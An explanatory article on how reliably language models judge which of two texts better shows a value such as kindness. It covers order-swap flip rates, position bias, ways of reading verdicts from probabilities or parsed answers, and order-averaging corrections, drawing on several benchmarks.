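# How reliably language models judge which of two texts better shows a value

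## What it means for a model to judge which text is kinder

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers also use language models as judges, showing them two texts and asking which is kinder, more honest or more caring. The answer is called a pairwise judgement. Developers use these judgements to train other models and to compare models' characters. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), for example, ranks chat models on kindness this way.

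Suppose a doctoral student writes that a journal has rejected the paper she worked on for two years. One reply reads, "I'm so sorry. You gave this everything, and the right journal will see that. Be gentle with yourself tonight." Another reads, "The reviewers are right that forty participants can't support the claim in your title. Drop the claim, keep the second experiment and send it to a smaller journal this month." The first reply comforts her but doesn't help her fix the paper. The second hurts to read, but it may have done her more good by next week.

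This pair has no established correct answer. Much depends on facts outside the two replies, such as whether she wanted company or a plan, and how soon her funding ends. But two people who agreed on all of those facts could still disagree, because one gives more weight to how she feels tonight and the other to her situation in a month. As Chang and colleagues put it, one person's "kind" may be another person's "fawning". Kindness is in this sense an evaluative property, meaning that calling a reply kind involves a judgement of value on which reasonable judges may differ.

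Written criteria give limited help in deciding which reply is kinder. Chang and colleagues give their judging models eight criteria for kindness. One favours actual caring over performative concern, which could count against the first reply for its stock phrases or the second for its coldness. Another favours attention to effects beyond the immediate exchange, which leans towards the blunt reply. Their full document also says that when kindness requires difficult truths, the response that comes from compassion rather than judgment should be preferred. The models are given only the eight criteria, but this clause would not settle much anyway, because a reader can rarely infer a motive from three sentences.

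Some pairs may have no winner. Two replies can be equally kind, as when they offer the same sympathy in slightly different words. They can also be hard to compare, because each shows more of a different part of kindness and there is no agreed way to weigh the parts against each other. Making a small improvement to one reply helps to tell these cases apart. If the two replies to the student were equally kind, adding "I know this hurts" to the blunt one should make it the kinder of the two. Many readers would still hesitate, which suggests that the replies were hard to compare rather than equal. A judge that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot report either case, and an option to declare a tie fits equal replies much better than replies that are hard to compare.

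### Pretrained and post-trained models

A pretrained model has been trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in existing text. A post-trained model is a pretrained model that developers have trained further to follow instructions or to behave as an assistant. If a pretrained model receives the two replies and the question "Which is kinder?", it will continue the document, perhaps with an answer, perhaps with a third reply or another question, as if the text were a questionnaire. A post-trained model will usually answer the question, though it may also decline or write that each reply is kind in its own way.

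Many papers use "base model" to mean a model that has only been pretrained. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) uses the term this way, comparing base versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with instruction-tuned variants. Other papers use it for whatever model the researchers started from. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) lists FlanT5 and Llama2-chat as base models, though both are instruction-tuned. Chang and colleagues call Llama 3.1 8b the base model of two "loving" versions, one given its persona by a prompt and the other by further training, so "base" there means only that the model lacks the persona. A finding about "base" models therefore may not show what pretraining alone can do.

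### Two ways to read a verdict

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A researcher can therefore end the prompt with "Answer:" and look up the probabilities of "A" and "B" without generating any text. Suppose the comforting reply is A and the blunt one is B, and the model gives 0.60 to "A", 0.20 to "B" and the remaining 0.20 to other openings such as "Both" or "I". Liusie and colleagues keep only the probabilities of the two labels and rescale them to sum to 1, so the probability of a verdict for A is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

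The log-odds express the same lean as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, here ln(0.60 / 0.20) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Zero means the model leans neither way, and −1.10 would be an equally strong lean towards B. Log-odds also fit the Bradley-Terry model, the usual method for turning many pairwise verdicts into one score per text. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the Bradley-Terry model as P(i beats j) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ)), where zᵢ and zⱼ are the scores of the two texts. The log-odds are therefore the difference zᵢ − zⱼ, and a gap of 1.10 always means odds of three to one.

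The log-odds don't show how much probability the model gave to "A" and "B" in total. If it had given 0.006 to "A" and 0.002 to "B", the log-odds would again be 1.10, even though more than 99% of the probability was on tokens that aren't verdicts. This is a real risk with post-trained models, because their training can concentrate almost all the probability on one first token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that, on a set of maths questions, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B put 0.995 on a single first token, while the pretrained version spread its probability more widely. If the favoured token in a comparison is "Both" or "I'm", the log-odds reflect only how the model split the small remaining probability between "A" and "B".

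*My Answer is C* (2024) compared instruction-tuned models' first-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions with the answers the models went on to write. It found that the probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers, and that this was most worrying on sensitive topics where models are likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers perturbed the questions. For one model, Mistral, the two kinds of answer matched and were about equally robust.

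The second way is to let the model write an answer and have a program extract the verdict. Chang and colleagues ask the model to end its answer with 0 (tie), 1 or 2 between a pair of tags. A prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) accepts A, B or a tie, but allows a tie only for "truly indistinguishable" responses, so the wording of the prompt affects what a judge can report. Parsing works with any model that can follow the format, including closed models whose owners reveal few or no probabilities. But it doesn't show how strongly the model prefers one text. If the program takes the most likely answer, a probability of 0.51 for A and a probability of 0.99 both come out as "A". To estimate the strength of the preference, Liusie and colleagues describe drawing several answers to the same prompt and calculating the share that names each text.

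Many judges write out their reasoning before the verdict, which changes what the verdict's probabilities mean. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely a judge's probability spreads over the possible verdicts. When OpenAI's GPT-4o picked winners in RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known preferred response, the average standard deviation (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.065 without prior reasoning and 0.002 with it. With prior reasoning, the verdict follows from one line of argument, so near-certainty that the comforting reply is kinder may reflect only that the reasoning happened to begin with the student's distress.

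The probabilities are still useful when used with care. Wang and colleagues found that averaging over the judge's whole distribution was more accurate than taking its most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. This is compatible with the warnings from 2024 as long as the probabilities come from the point where the judge gives its verdict, which in a free-form answer is often not the first token.

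### Why researchers compare pairs

Asking a model which of two replies is kinder avoids the need for a numerical scale. The alternative is to show it one reply and ask how kind it is from 1 to 10, but a 7 in kindness has no agreed meaning. Liusie and colleagues started from the observation that people often find it easier to choose between two options than to grade each one.

They tested whether the same holds for models. One of their datasets contains 100 passages, each with 16 machine-written summaries that people had rated for qualities such as coherence and fluency. Each model scored the summaries one at a time and also compared them in pairs. The researchers measured how well the ranking from each method correlated with the human ratings, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For coherence, FlanT5-3B reached 14.5 with direct scoring and 51.2 with pairs, while Llama2-chat-13B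 reached 9.9 and 40.9. ChatGPT, a far larger model, reached 45.1 with direct scoring. The smallest model they tested was close to zero on this dataset with either method.

One rival method in those results averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability of each, instead of taking the one number the model writes. With it, Llama2-chat-13B reached 53.2 on coherence, well above its result with pairs, although comparing pairs worked better in most of the other settings.

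Licht and colleagues later tested models on properties closer to kindness than coherence is, namely fear in survey answers about immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Comparing pairs worked better than asking for plain scores, which tend to bunch on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. But single scores weighted by probability, with five worked examples in the prompt, matched or beat pairs on all three tasks. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the rank correlation with human judgements of grandstanding was 0.66 with these scores and 0.56 with pairs. In these tests, the models did not show the advantage that people get from comparing. Single scores also take much less computation, since 100 texts need 100 scores but make 4,950 possible pairs.

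Whether a model judges better by comparing pairs or by scoring each text separately also depends on the model. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did somewhat better with pairs on RewardBench (90.5% correct against 88.0%), while smaller models often did better with single scores. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, got 33.4% right when it had to name a winner without reasoning first, but 81.6% when it scored each response separately. In 2023, by contrast, the small models were the ones that gained from pairs, probably in part because they handled a ten-point scale badly.

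Comparing two texts also magnifies any difference between them, relevant or not. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs of MT-Bench responses for which a judge had already given its preference. Another model rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. Judges that compared pairs switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases, against 9% for judges that scored each response alone. In another test, both responses followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style. Judges called a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of pairs, depending on the model, but when they scored each response alone, the two scores were identical at least 84% of the time.

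That 35% can't simply be read as an error rate for kindness, because a polite tone may well be part of what makes a reply kind, whereas it has no bearing on whether a text has three paragraphs. The instructions for the flattering rewrite asked for courtesy, consideration and an encouraging tone, and a judge of kindness might properly count all three. But style still has more influence when two texts are compared side by side, and the two replies to the student differ most in style.

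Pairwise comparison is still the standard way to collect preferences for training. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes it as the method used for preference collection and alignment, while single scores are used when an application needs an absolute mark, as in grading.

### Judging a value and preferring it

A model that judges which of two replies is kinder is comparing the replies. Whether it would put kindness ahead of honesty when it cannot have both is a separate question, which Chiu and colleagues built a test called LitmusValues to study. The test presents a model with dilemmas that trade one value against another and ranks that model's values. In one dilemma from the same project, an AI system that helps run an energy grid discovers that another system has been misreporting its efficiency, but exposing the misreporting could lead to power cuts. The model's choice shows which value it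 ranks higher, but is not evidence that it can tell which of two texts is more honest.

A model can recognise a value well without favouring it, or favour it without recognising it well. For example, it might identify the more honest text every time but still choose a comforting lie when it has to act, or it might favour honesty in every dilemma but mistake bluntness for it. Evaluators blur this difference when they ask only which reply is "better", because the judge must then decide both which qualities matter and which reply has more of them. Showing a value is different from both recognising and favouring it. Chang and colleagues give more weight to judges that score well on a value themselves, but concede that this may fail for some traits, since kind models are probably better judges of kindness but plainspoken models may be no better at judging plainspokenness.

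A judge is reliable to the extent that it returns the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to judge each of 29 closely matched pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The order of the two texts varied at random between trials, so some of this inconsistency may reflect order rather than chance. The judges kept naming winners even though their average scores for the two sets of responses differed by less than 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

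Validity is the degree to which the verdicts measure what they are supposed to measure, and the usual evidence for it is agreement with human judges. A judge that always picked the longer reply would be perfectly reliable but have no validity as a judge of kindness.

Evaluative competence is the ability to judge texts by the property itself across cases, rather than by their position, their wording or the usual surface signs of the property. If only the kinder reply in each pair of a test set contained the word "sorry", a program that searched for that word would agree with people on every pair. But it would also choose "I'm so sorry, but some people just aren't cut out for research" over the blunt advice about the title.

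## How often a verdict survives reversing the order

A reliable judge of kindness should pick the same reply as the kinder one regardless of which it reads first. An order swap tests this by showing the judge the same pair in both orders. If the judge picks the comforting reply to the doctoral student when that reply comes first, but the blunt reply when the blunt one comes first, the pair counts as a flip.

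If the judge must always pick one of the two texts, a flip means that it picked the same slot twice. A first-slot flip is a pair on which it chose the first text in both orders, and a second-slot flip is a pair on which it chose the second text in both. The flip rate is the share of all pairs that flip:

flip rate = first-slot flips + second-slot flips

The net position score measures which way the judge leans. Each verdict for the first slot counts +1, each verdict for the second slot counts −1 and a tie counts 0, and the score is the average over both orders. When the judge names the same text twice, its two verdicts contribute +1 and −1 and cancel out. Without ties, therefore:

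net position score = first-slot flips − second-slot flips

A judge that never flips scores 0, but so does a judge with 20% first-slot flips and 20% second-slot flips, even though its verdict changes with the order on two pairs in five.

### What guessing would produce

A judge that ignores the texts and tosses a fair coin each time flips on half of all pairs, because two of the four equally likely outcomes (first-first and second-second) are flips. A judge with a position lock always picks the same slot, so it flips on every pair and scores +1 or −1. A guesser that favours one slot falls in between. If it picks the first slot 80% of the time, it flips on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs.

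Randomness alone cannot push the expected flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict changes when the order is reversed, above 50%. If a judge picks a given text with probability x in either order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), which is at most 50%. A flip rate well above that is a sign that the order of the texts affects the verdict.

Lower flip rates are harder to interpret. A judge that flips on 20% of pairs might be picking at random on 40% of them and choosing the same text every time on the rest. Or it might favor one text in every pair but pick the other in about one call in nine, which also gives a flip rate of about 20%. Flips of this second kind favor the first and second slots equally, so flips that mostly favor one slot are better evidence of position bias than the flip rate alone.

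In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave judges the same prompts three times to check for randomness. They concluded that random variation did not explain the position bias of capable judges.

### Judges of kindness and other values

EigenBench is the available test most relevant to how order affects judgements of value. It draws a scenario, usually a question from the forum r/AskReddit, and two models reply to it without knowing that another model will judge them. A third model judges the replies without knowing which models wrote them. For the kindness ranking, this judge receives the eight criteria and writes a reflection on each reply separately. Then, in a new call, it receives both replies and both reflections and gives one verdict per criterion.

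Chang and colleagues collect every comparison in both orders. They fit an extended Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts, allowing for ties and for differences in how judges interpret the criteria. They then combine the judgments into one score per model.

The test of whether the reflections make judges more consistent used five small models in two arrangements, with the same scenarios and no ties allowed. In one, the judge reflected on both replies and gave its verdict in a single call. In the other, it wrote the separate reflections first. The flip rates below are the sums of the two published columns for each arrangement.

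| Judge | Single call: first-slot flips | Single call: second-slot flips | Single call: flip rate | Separate reflections: first-slot flips | Separate reflections: second-slot flips | Separate reflections: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2% | 40% | 42% | 2% | 26% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 7% | 21% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 9% | 18% | 27% | 13% | 2% | 15% |
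| GPT-4.1 Nano | 42% | 3% | 45% | 24% | 3% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 4% | 27% | 17% | 2% | 19% |

For every 100 pairs, Claude 3 Haiku in the single-call arrangement chose the first slot in both orders on 2, the second slot in both orders on 40, and the same reply in both orders on 58. Its net position score was 0.02 − 0.40 = −0.38. Of the 200 verdicts on those pairs, 138 went to the second slot, one from each of the 58 consistent pairs and two from each of the 40 pairs on which it chose that slot both times. If Chang and colleagues had used only one order, the winner on 42 of the 100 pairs would have depended on which reply they put first.

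With separate reflections, first-slot flips stayed at 2% and second-slot flips fell to 26%. The judge chose the same text in both orders on 72 pairs, up from 58, and its score moved to −0.24. This is a real improvement, but reversing the order still changed the verdict on more than a quarter of the pairs, almost always in favour of the second slot.

GPT-4.1 Nano had the opposite bias. It chose the first slot in both orders on 42% of pairs in a single call and on 24% with separate reflections, and it chose the second slot in both orders on 3% of pairs with either method. Pooling equal numbers of single-call verdicts from this model and Claude 3 Haiku would give 22% first-slot flips and 21.5% second-slot flips. The pooled position score would be only +0.005, but the flip rate would be 43.5%.

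The same cancellation occurs across all five judges. Their average flip rate fell from 32.4% to 20.8% with separate reflections, but their average position score was +0.036 in both arrangements, so the average score alone doesn't reveal the drop in flips.

The direction of a judge's bias also varied. Claude 3.5 Haiku leaned towards the first slot in a single call and towards the second with separate reflections, while GPT-4o Mini did the reverse, so a bias measured with one prompt may not hold with another.

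The single-call judge also had instructions to reflect, so this experiment tests the effect of considering each reply by itself before seeing the two side by side, not the effect of reflection. The description of the test doesn't name the value system that supplied the criteria. The paper uses conservatism and deep ecology as well as kindness, so the percentages are evidence about judgements of value, but perhaps not about kindness alone. The paper gives no margins of error for them. If the judge tends to favour the same position on all eight criteria, there are far fewer independent observations than verdicts.

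### A small net bias with many changed verdicts

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, ran a larger order-swap test. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of model-written responses in seven languages, and a human annotator compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models then judged the same pairs in both orders and could declare a tie. Most of the criteria concern general quality. Truthfulness and safety are closer to values, but the annotators judged which response was more truthful and which was less harmful, not which one showed more honesty or care.

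The judges kept their verdicts in only 64.8% of comparisons, even though the mean position score was only +0.14. The flip rate, the share of comparisons in which reversing the order changed the winner, was 19.2%. The judges chose the first slot in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both in 4.2%. In the remaining 16.0%, the judge must have declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Those verdicts also failed to survive the swap, but this is a milder failure than naming two different winners.

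The tie option also changes what guessing would produce. A judge that picked at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would keep its verdict on a third of pairs, flip on two ninths (22%) and waver on the other four ninths. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest judges, kept its verdict on 31.1% of pairs, slightly less often than guessing would. It flipped on 49.2%, more than twice as often as guessing would, nearly always choosing whichever text came first.

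The larger judges did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped on 3.3% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 on 5.5% and GPT-5 on 7.1%. They kept between 83% and 87% of their verdicts, counting a tie in both orders as a verdict kept. All these percentages exclude comparisons in which either order produced no readable verdict. Such comparisons averaged 15.5% of the total and were far more common for the smallest models.

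Models with scores near zero can differ widely in how often they keep their verdicts when the order is reversed. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.01, but Qwen kept only 68.1% of its verdicts, while Gemini kept 86.8%. Qwen chose the first slot in both orders on 4.9% of pairs and the second slot in both orders on 5.7%, so these flips almost cancelled in the score. On another 21.3% of pairs, it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, and those changes must have nearly cancelled too.

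The ranking of the criteria also depends on the measure used. Mikhailov and colleagues report that position bias was strongest for relevance (+0.20) and weakest for naturalness (+0.06), but the flip rate was slightly higher for naturalness (21.8%) than for relevance (20.8%). Naturalness had the lower position bias because its flips were more evenly divided between the slots.

Flips can cancel in this way because a judge may favour different positions on different material. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models comparing résumés and colours favoured the first option when all the options were of high quality, and later options when quality was lower. A test set with an even mix of good and poor options could therefore give a score near zero for a judge whose verdicts depend heavily on order. Comparing résumés or colours doesn't involve judging kindness or honesty, but a set of replies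 to people in distress could easily contain both good and poor ones.

Accuracy figures can hide flips for the same reason. When each pair has a known better text and the judge must choose one, the position score equals the judge's accuracy when the better text comes first minus its accuracy when the better text comes second. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, tested five models on pairs of answers to open-ended questions, where people had rated one answer above the other. Gemini 2 picked the preferred answer 64.9% of the time when it came first and 69.6% when it came second. The 4.7-point difference is only a lower limit on the flip rate. The rate could be anywhere from 4.7%, if the errors in the two orders overlapped as much as possible, to 65.5%, if they fell on entirely different pairs. Narrowing that range requires comparing the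 verdicts pair by pair.

### Nearly identical stories

Lech Mazur (2026), a benchmark developer, asked judges to compare two lightly edited versions of the same short story, showing them each pair in both orders. The test concerns the general quality of stories, not a value. Mazur announced the results on social media on 21 April 2026 and put the per-case metrics, raw judge outputs and parsed answers in a public GitHub repository named position_bias.

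When the order of the two texts was reversed, the median model changed its verdict on 45% of the pairs on which it gave decisive answers. That is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though the models were allowed not to choose. GPT-5.4, at its high reasoning setting, did worst, changing its verdict on 66%. For a story about a midnight bakery, it answered "1" in both orders, preferring whichever version came first. Unbiased guessing would be very unlikely to produce a rate of 66% over many pairs, so the order of the texts must have influenced the verdicts.

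On average, the models picked the version shown first 63% of the time, a position score of +0.26. A judge with that score and the median flip rate would choose the first version in both orders for 35.5% of pairs and the second version in both orders for 9.5%, so about a fifth of its flips would favor the second version. The models also rated stories from 1 to 7, and being shown first raised a story's rating by an average of 0.26 points. Mistral Large 3 instead tended to rate the second story higher.

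Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but it apparently took a side on only 55% of the pairs. In Mazur's view, ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 best combined few flips with many decisive answers.

Mazur's 45% isn't directly comparable with the 19.2% in PRIMEAPE, because Mazur counts flips only among decisive answers and PRIMEAPE counts them among all pairs with readable verdicts. The different denominators alone probably don't explain the gap between GPT-5's 7.1% and GPT-5.4's 66%. The models, prompts and texts also differ, most obviously in that PRIMEAPE compared responses from separate models, while Mazur compared nearly identical stories.

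### Whether closer pairs flip more

It seems natural that a judge would change its verdict more often when the order is reversed if the two texts are closer in quality. The Bradley-Terry model expresses this precisely if we add a bonus for the text shown first. The log-odds that the judge picks that text then equal its quality score minus the other text's score, plus the bonus.

Suppose a judge always gives its more probable answer, scores the comforting reply 1.10 higher than the blunt one, and adds a bonus of 0.50 to whichever reply comes first. The log-odds in favour of the comforting reply are 1.60 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, so the judge picks it both times. If the comforting reply scored only 0.30 higher, the log-odds would be 0.80 and −0.20, and the verdict would flip. Such a judge's verdict flips exactly when the difference between the two scores is smaller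 than the bonus.

If a single fixed bonus for one slot caused the flips, close pairs would flip more often, and every flip would favor that slot. Claude 3 Haiku nearly fit this pattern, with 2% for one slot and 40% for the other. The naturalness judges in PRIMEAPE did not, so a fixed bonus, which researchers can estimate and subtract, can't be the whole explanation.

Shi and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the two texts. They collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on two benchmarks of general quality, one of chat responses and one of software-development tasks. They also found that the length of the texts had little influence on the bias.

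The study had no independent ratings, so it measured the quality gap between two candidates from the judge's own verdicts, counting each flip as half a win for each candidate. Leaving out ties, suppose one candidate wins a share W of pairs in both orders and loses a share L in both, while the verdict flips on the remaining share F. The candidate's overall win rate is W + F/2, and the quality gap is the distance between this rate and one half, which equals |W − L| / 2. Since W + L = 1 − F, the gap can never be larger than (1 − F) / 2. A judge that flips on 60% of pairs can show a gap of at most 0.20, however different the candidates really are, while a judge that flips on 10% can show a gap of up to 0.45. Some of the link between small gaps and frequent flips therefore comes from the formula. Ratings by people, or by a separate set of judges, would avoid this problem.

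Labruna and colleagues made the choice harder in steps. The first version had 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer, a plausible wrong answer and a passage that showed which was correct. The second kept the answers but removed the passage. In the third, they replaced both answers with irrelevant ones. They gave every pair to five models in both orders.

Order made little difference when the models were given the passage. Gemini 1.5 chose the correct answer 93.0% of the time when it came first and 90.9% when it came second. Without the passage, those rates fell to 76.5% and 61.2%. When both answers were irrelevant and the researchers arbitrarily designated one as the target, Gemini 1.5 chose the target 61.6% of the time when it came first and 26.2% when it came second. The difference between the two orders grew from each condition to the next for all five models, though some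 switched between favoring the first answer and favoring the second.

Three conditions are too few to establish that this growth is exponential, as the paper describes it. The last condition is also the weakest evidence, because some models gave no valid answer to up to a quarter of its questions. The step from the first version to the second is more informative. Only the evidence changed and the answers stayed the same, so the growing effect of order came from the judge's uncertainty, not from a change in how close the two texts were.

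The strongest order effects in the study came from a task that involves personal judgement. The models had to say which of two Reddit comments had changed the mind of the person it addressed, without seeing that person's original post. The dataset pairs each successful comment with the most similar unsuccessful one in the same thread. Gemma-3-12B picked the successful comment 30.2% of the time when it came first and 82.3% when it came second, so it must have changed its verdict on at least 52% of the pairs. All five models leaned towards the second comment. Labruna and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from online debates that a stronger argument often follows a weaker one, which is plausible but untested. The task differs from the others in too many ways to isolate the effect of similarity between the two comments. It also concerns persuasiveness, and a persuasive comment need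 not be honest or kind.

PRIMEAPE allows another check because its annotators could declare ties. If judges flip because the two texts are close, they should flip most on the criteria where people most often declared ties. The table shows the share of human ties for each criterion beside the judges' results. The figures for flips and for changes between a tie and a winner are calculated from the published results.

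| Criterion | Human ties | Judges' flip rate | Tie in one order only | Verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.6% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 64.2% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% | 15.5% | 22.6% | 61.9% |
| Relevance | 42.7% | 20.8% | 17.3% | 61.9% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% | 21.8% | 12.7% | 65.5% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% | 21.8% | 7.9% | 70.3% |

Judges flipped from one winner to the other less often on safety and truthfulness, where people saw the most ties, than on overall quality, where people saw the fewest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if closer pairs simply led to more flips. But judges also switched between a tie and a winner much more often on safety and truthfulness, so when a tie is available, some of the instability that closeness causes may appear as these switches instead of flips. Judges kept the highest share of their verdicts on overall quality, as we would expect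 if closeness causes instability, but the other four criteria do not follow the expected order.

This comparison is rough. The criteria differ in more than closeness, and the judges' figures weight each language equally, whereas the human ties are pooled across languages, with English contributing more than half. The published results also don't separate consistent ties from consistent winners. Judges may have declared a tie in both orders on many of the safety pairs, and if so, they flipped on more than 16.2% of the rest.

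The evidence supports the claim that order matters more when a judge has little other basis for choosing, which differs somewhat from the usual claim. This happens when two stories are nearly identical, or when a factual question is given without its passage. It may also happen with the two replies to the doctoral student. They share hardly a phrase, but one offers comfort and the other useful advice, and a judge may have no clear preference between them. For judgements of kindness, a measure of how similar two texts look could therefore miss many of the pairs whose verdicts are most likely to flip. A better test would take pairs that many people had voted on and check whether judges' verdicts flip more often where the votes were more evenly split.

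## What order swapping corrects and what it cannot

Researchers often correct for position bias by averaging a judge's verdicts over an order swap. A simple model shows what this achieves. Suppose one of the two texts is the kinder by whatever standard the test uses. Let d be the evidence for that text that the judge detects, and let b be the judge's position bias, with positive values favouring the first slot. The log-odds that the judge chooses the kinder text are then:

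- d + b when the kinder text comes first
- d − b when it comes second

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a bonus for the text in one slot. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) fitted it to the verdicts of 21 language models in *DIAL*. The average of the two log-odds is d, and half their difference is b. If this version of the Bradley-Terry model is right, taking the average removes the position bias completely.

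### Averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities

Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose d is 0.5, so the judge slightly favours the kinder text. Without position bias, it chooses that text with probability 0.622 in either order. With a position bias b of 2, the log-odds are 2.5 in one order and −1.5 in the other, which correspond to probabilities of 0.924 and 0.182. The average of the log-odds is still 0.5, which converts to 0.622, but the average of the probabilities is only 0.553.

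| d | b | Kinder text first | Kinder text second | Average probability | Probability from average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.924 | 0.182 | 0.553 | 0.622 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.862 | 0.953 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.622 |

Cai and colleagues prove that averaging probabilities never changes the winner under this model, because the average is above one half exactly when d is above zero. It does pull the result towards one half whenever b and d are both nonzero. If p is the probability without position bias, the exact relation is:

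average − ½ = (p − ½) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²), where u = tanh(d/2) and t = tanh(b/2)

Averaging the two orders pulls the probabilities for close pairs toward one half proportionally more than those for clear pairs. With b at 2, the probability for a pair with d = 0.5 keeps 44% of its distance from one half, while that for a pair with d = 3 keeps 80%. The averages also no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Once a judge has compared three texts with one another, generally no set of scores reproduces all the averaged probabilities. The error can be small in practice, since averaging mostly rescales the scores when the bias is modest.

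A judge that gives one written verdict per order loses more information. With d at 0.5 and b at 2, it will most likely pick the first text both times. The pair then counts as a flip, and if each text gets half a win, the result no longer shows the judge's slight preference for the kinder text.

Drawing many verdicts in each order shows which text the model leans toward, but position bias increases the number of verdicts needed. Putting the average two standard errors above one half takes about 63 verdicts without position bias and about 154 when b is 2.

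Averaging log-odds avoids this loss if the model's owner reveals the probabilities. Otherwise, researchers must estimate them from repeated answers, which fails when the bias is strong. If the judge chooses the first text in all 20 answers, the estimated probability of that choice is 1 and its log-odds are infinite.

### When the bias differs between pairs

In the model, each judge's bias b is the same for every pair. Researchers don't need this assumption if they average the log-odds over both orders of each pair, because any bias on that pair cancels. They do need it if they estimate b on some pairs and subtract that estimate from the log-odds on others.

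Suppose a judge's bias towards the first text is 1 on average but 2 on pairs that set comfort against blunt advice. On the two replies to the doctoral student, the judge slightly favours the blunt one, so d for the comforting reply is −0.5. If the comforting reply comes first, its log-odds are −0.5 + 2 = 1.5. Subtracting the average bias of 1 leaves 0.5, so the corrected score wrongly favours the comforting reply.

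If b can vary freely, a single pair can never show that the model is wrong, because any two log-odds can be written as d + b and d − b. For example, the judge might detect the useful advice in the blunt reply only when that reply comes first. The order would then change the evidence the judge detects, and d would be an average of two different readings of the pair.

If b is the same for all pairs, half the difference between the two log-odds should be about the same on every pair. In PRIMEAPE, the flips on naturalness went in both directions, which suggests that this would not hold for many judges.

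Cai and colleagues simulated a bias that varied between pairs but still fitted a single bias, b, for each judge. They used ten items, four judges, and 20,000 simulated verdicts from the judges and 800 from people. They compared the estimated ranking with the true one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. As the standard deviation of the bias across pairs rose from 0 to 1, tau fell from 0.978 to 0.932, which was still better than the 0.894 from the 800 human verdicts alone.

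These results are encouraging, but the simulated variation was random and unrelated to the items' content. A judge whose bias was larger when one of the items was a comforting reply could distort the ranking much more.

### Position lock

In the last row of the earlier table, b is so large that the judge almost always chooses the first slot, and the average is 0.500. A judge with no position bias and no preference would have the same average. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) studies how this affects measurements of models' values.

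They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each with two options that favour different values, such as consistency or mercy. Nine models from five providers answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter. In 20 of the draws one option was A, and in the other 20 it was B. For each dilemma, Won and colleagues calculated P, the share of draws in which the model chose a designated option. They summarised each model with an index called extremity:

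extremity = average over dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

A model scores 1 if it always chooses the same option on each dilemma. It scores 0 if it is evenly divided on every dilemma or if it always answers "B". On one fairness dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 draws under both labellings, so its P was exactly 0.5. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed, and its P was 0.93.

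To tell the two cases apart, Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model's majority letter was the same under both labellings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9. The other six models were each locked on four or fewer. The three models with the most locked dilemmas also had the lowest extremity (0.06 for DeepSeek, 0.34 for Opus and 0.48 for Sonnet). Across all nine models, the correlation between extremity and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986, mostly because a locked dilemma by definition adds almost nothing to extremity.

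Some locks will occur by chance. An indifferent model is equally likely to answer "A" or "B" on each draw, so its majority letter may happen to be the same twice. The chance floor follows in three steps:

- The probability of exactly ten of each letter in 20 draws is 184,756 / 1,048,576 = 0.176.
- The probability of a majority for A is (1 − 0.176) / 2 = 0.412, and the same holds for B.
- The probability of the same majority under both labellings is 2 × 0.412² = 0.339.

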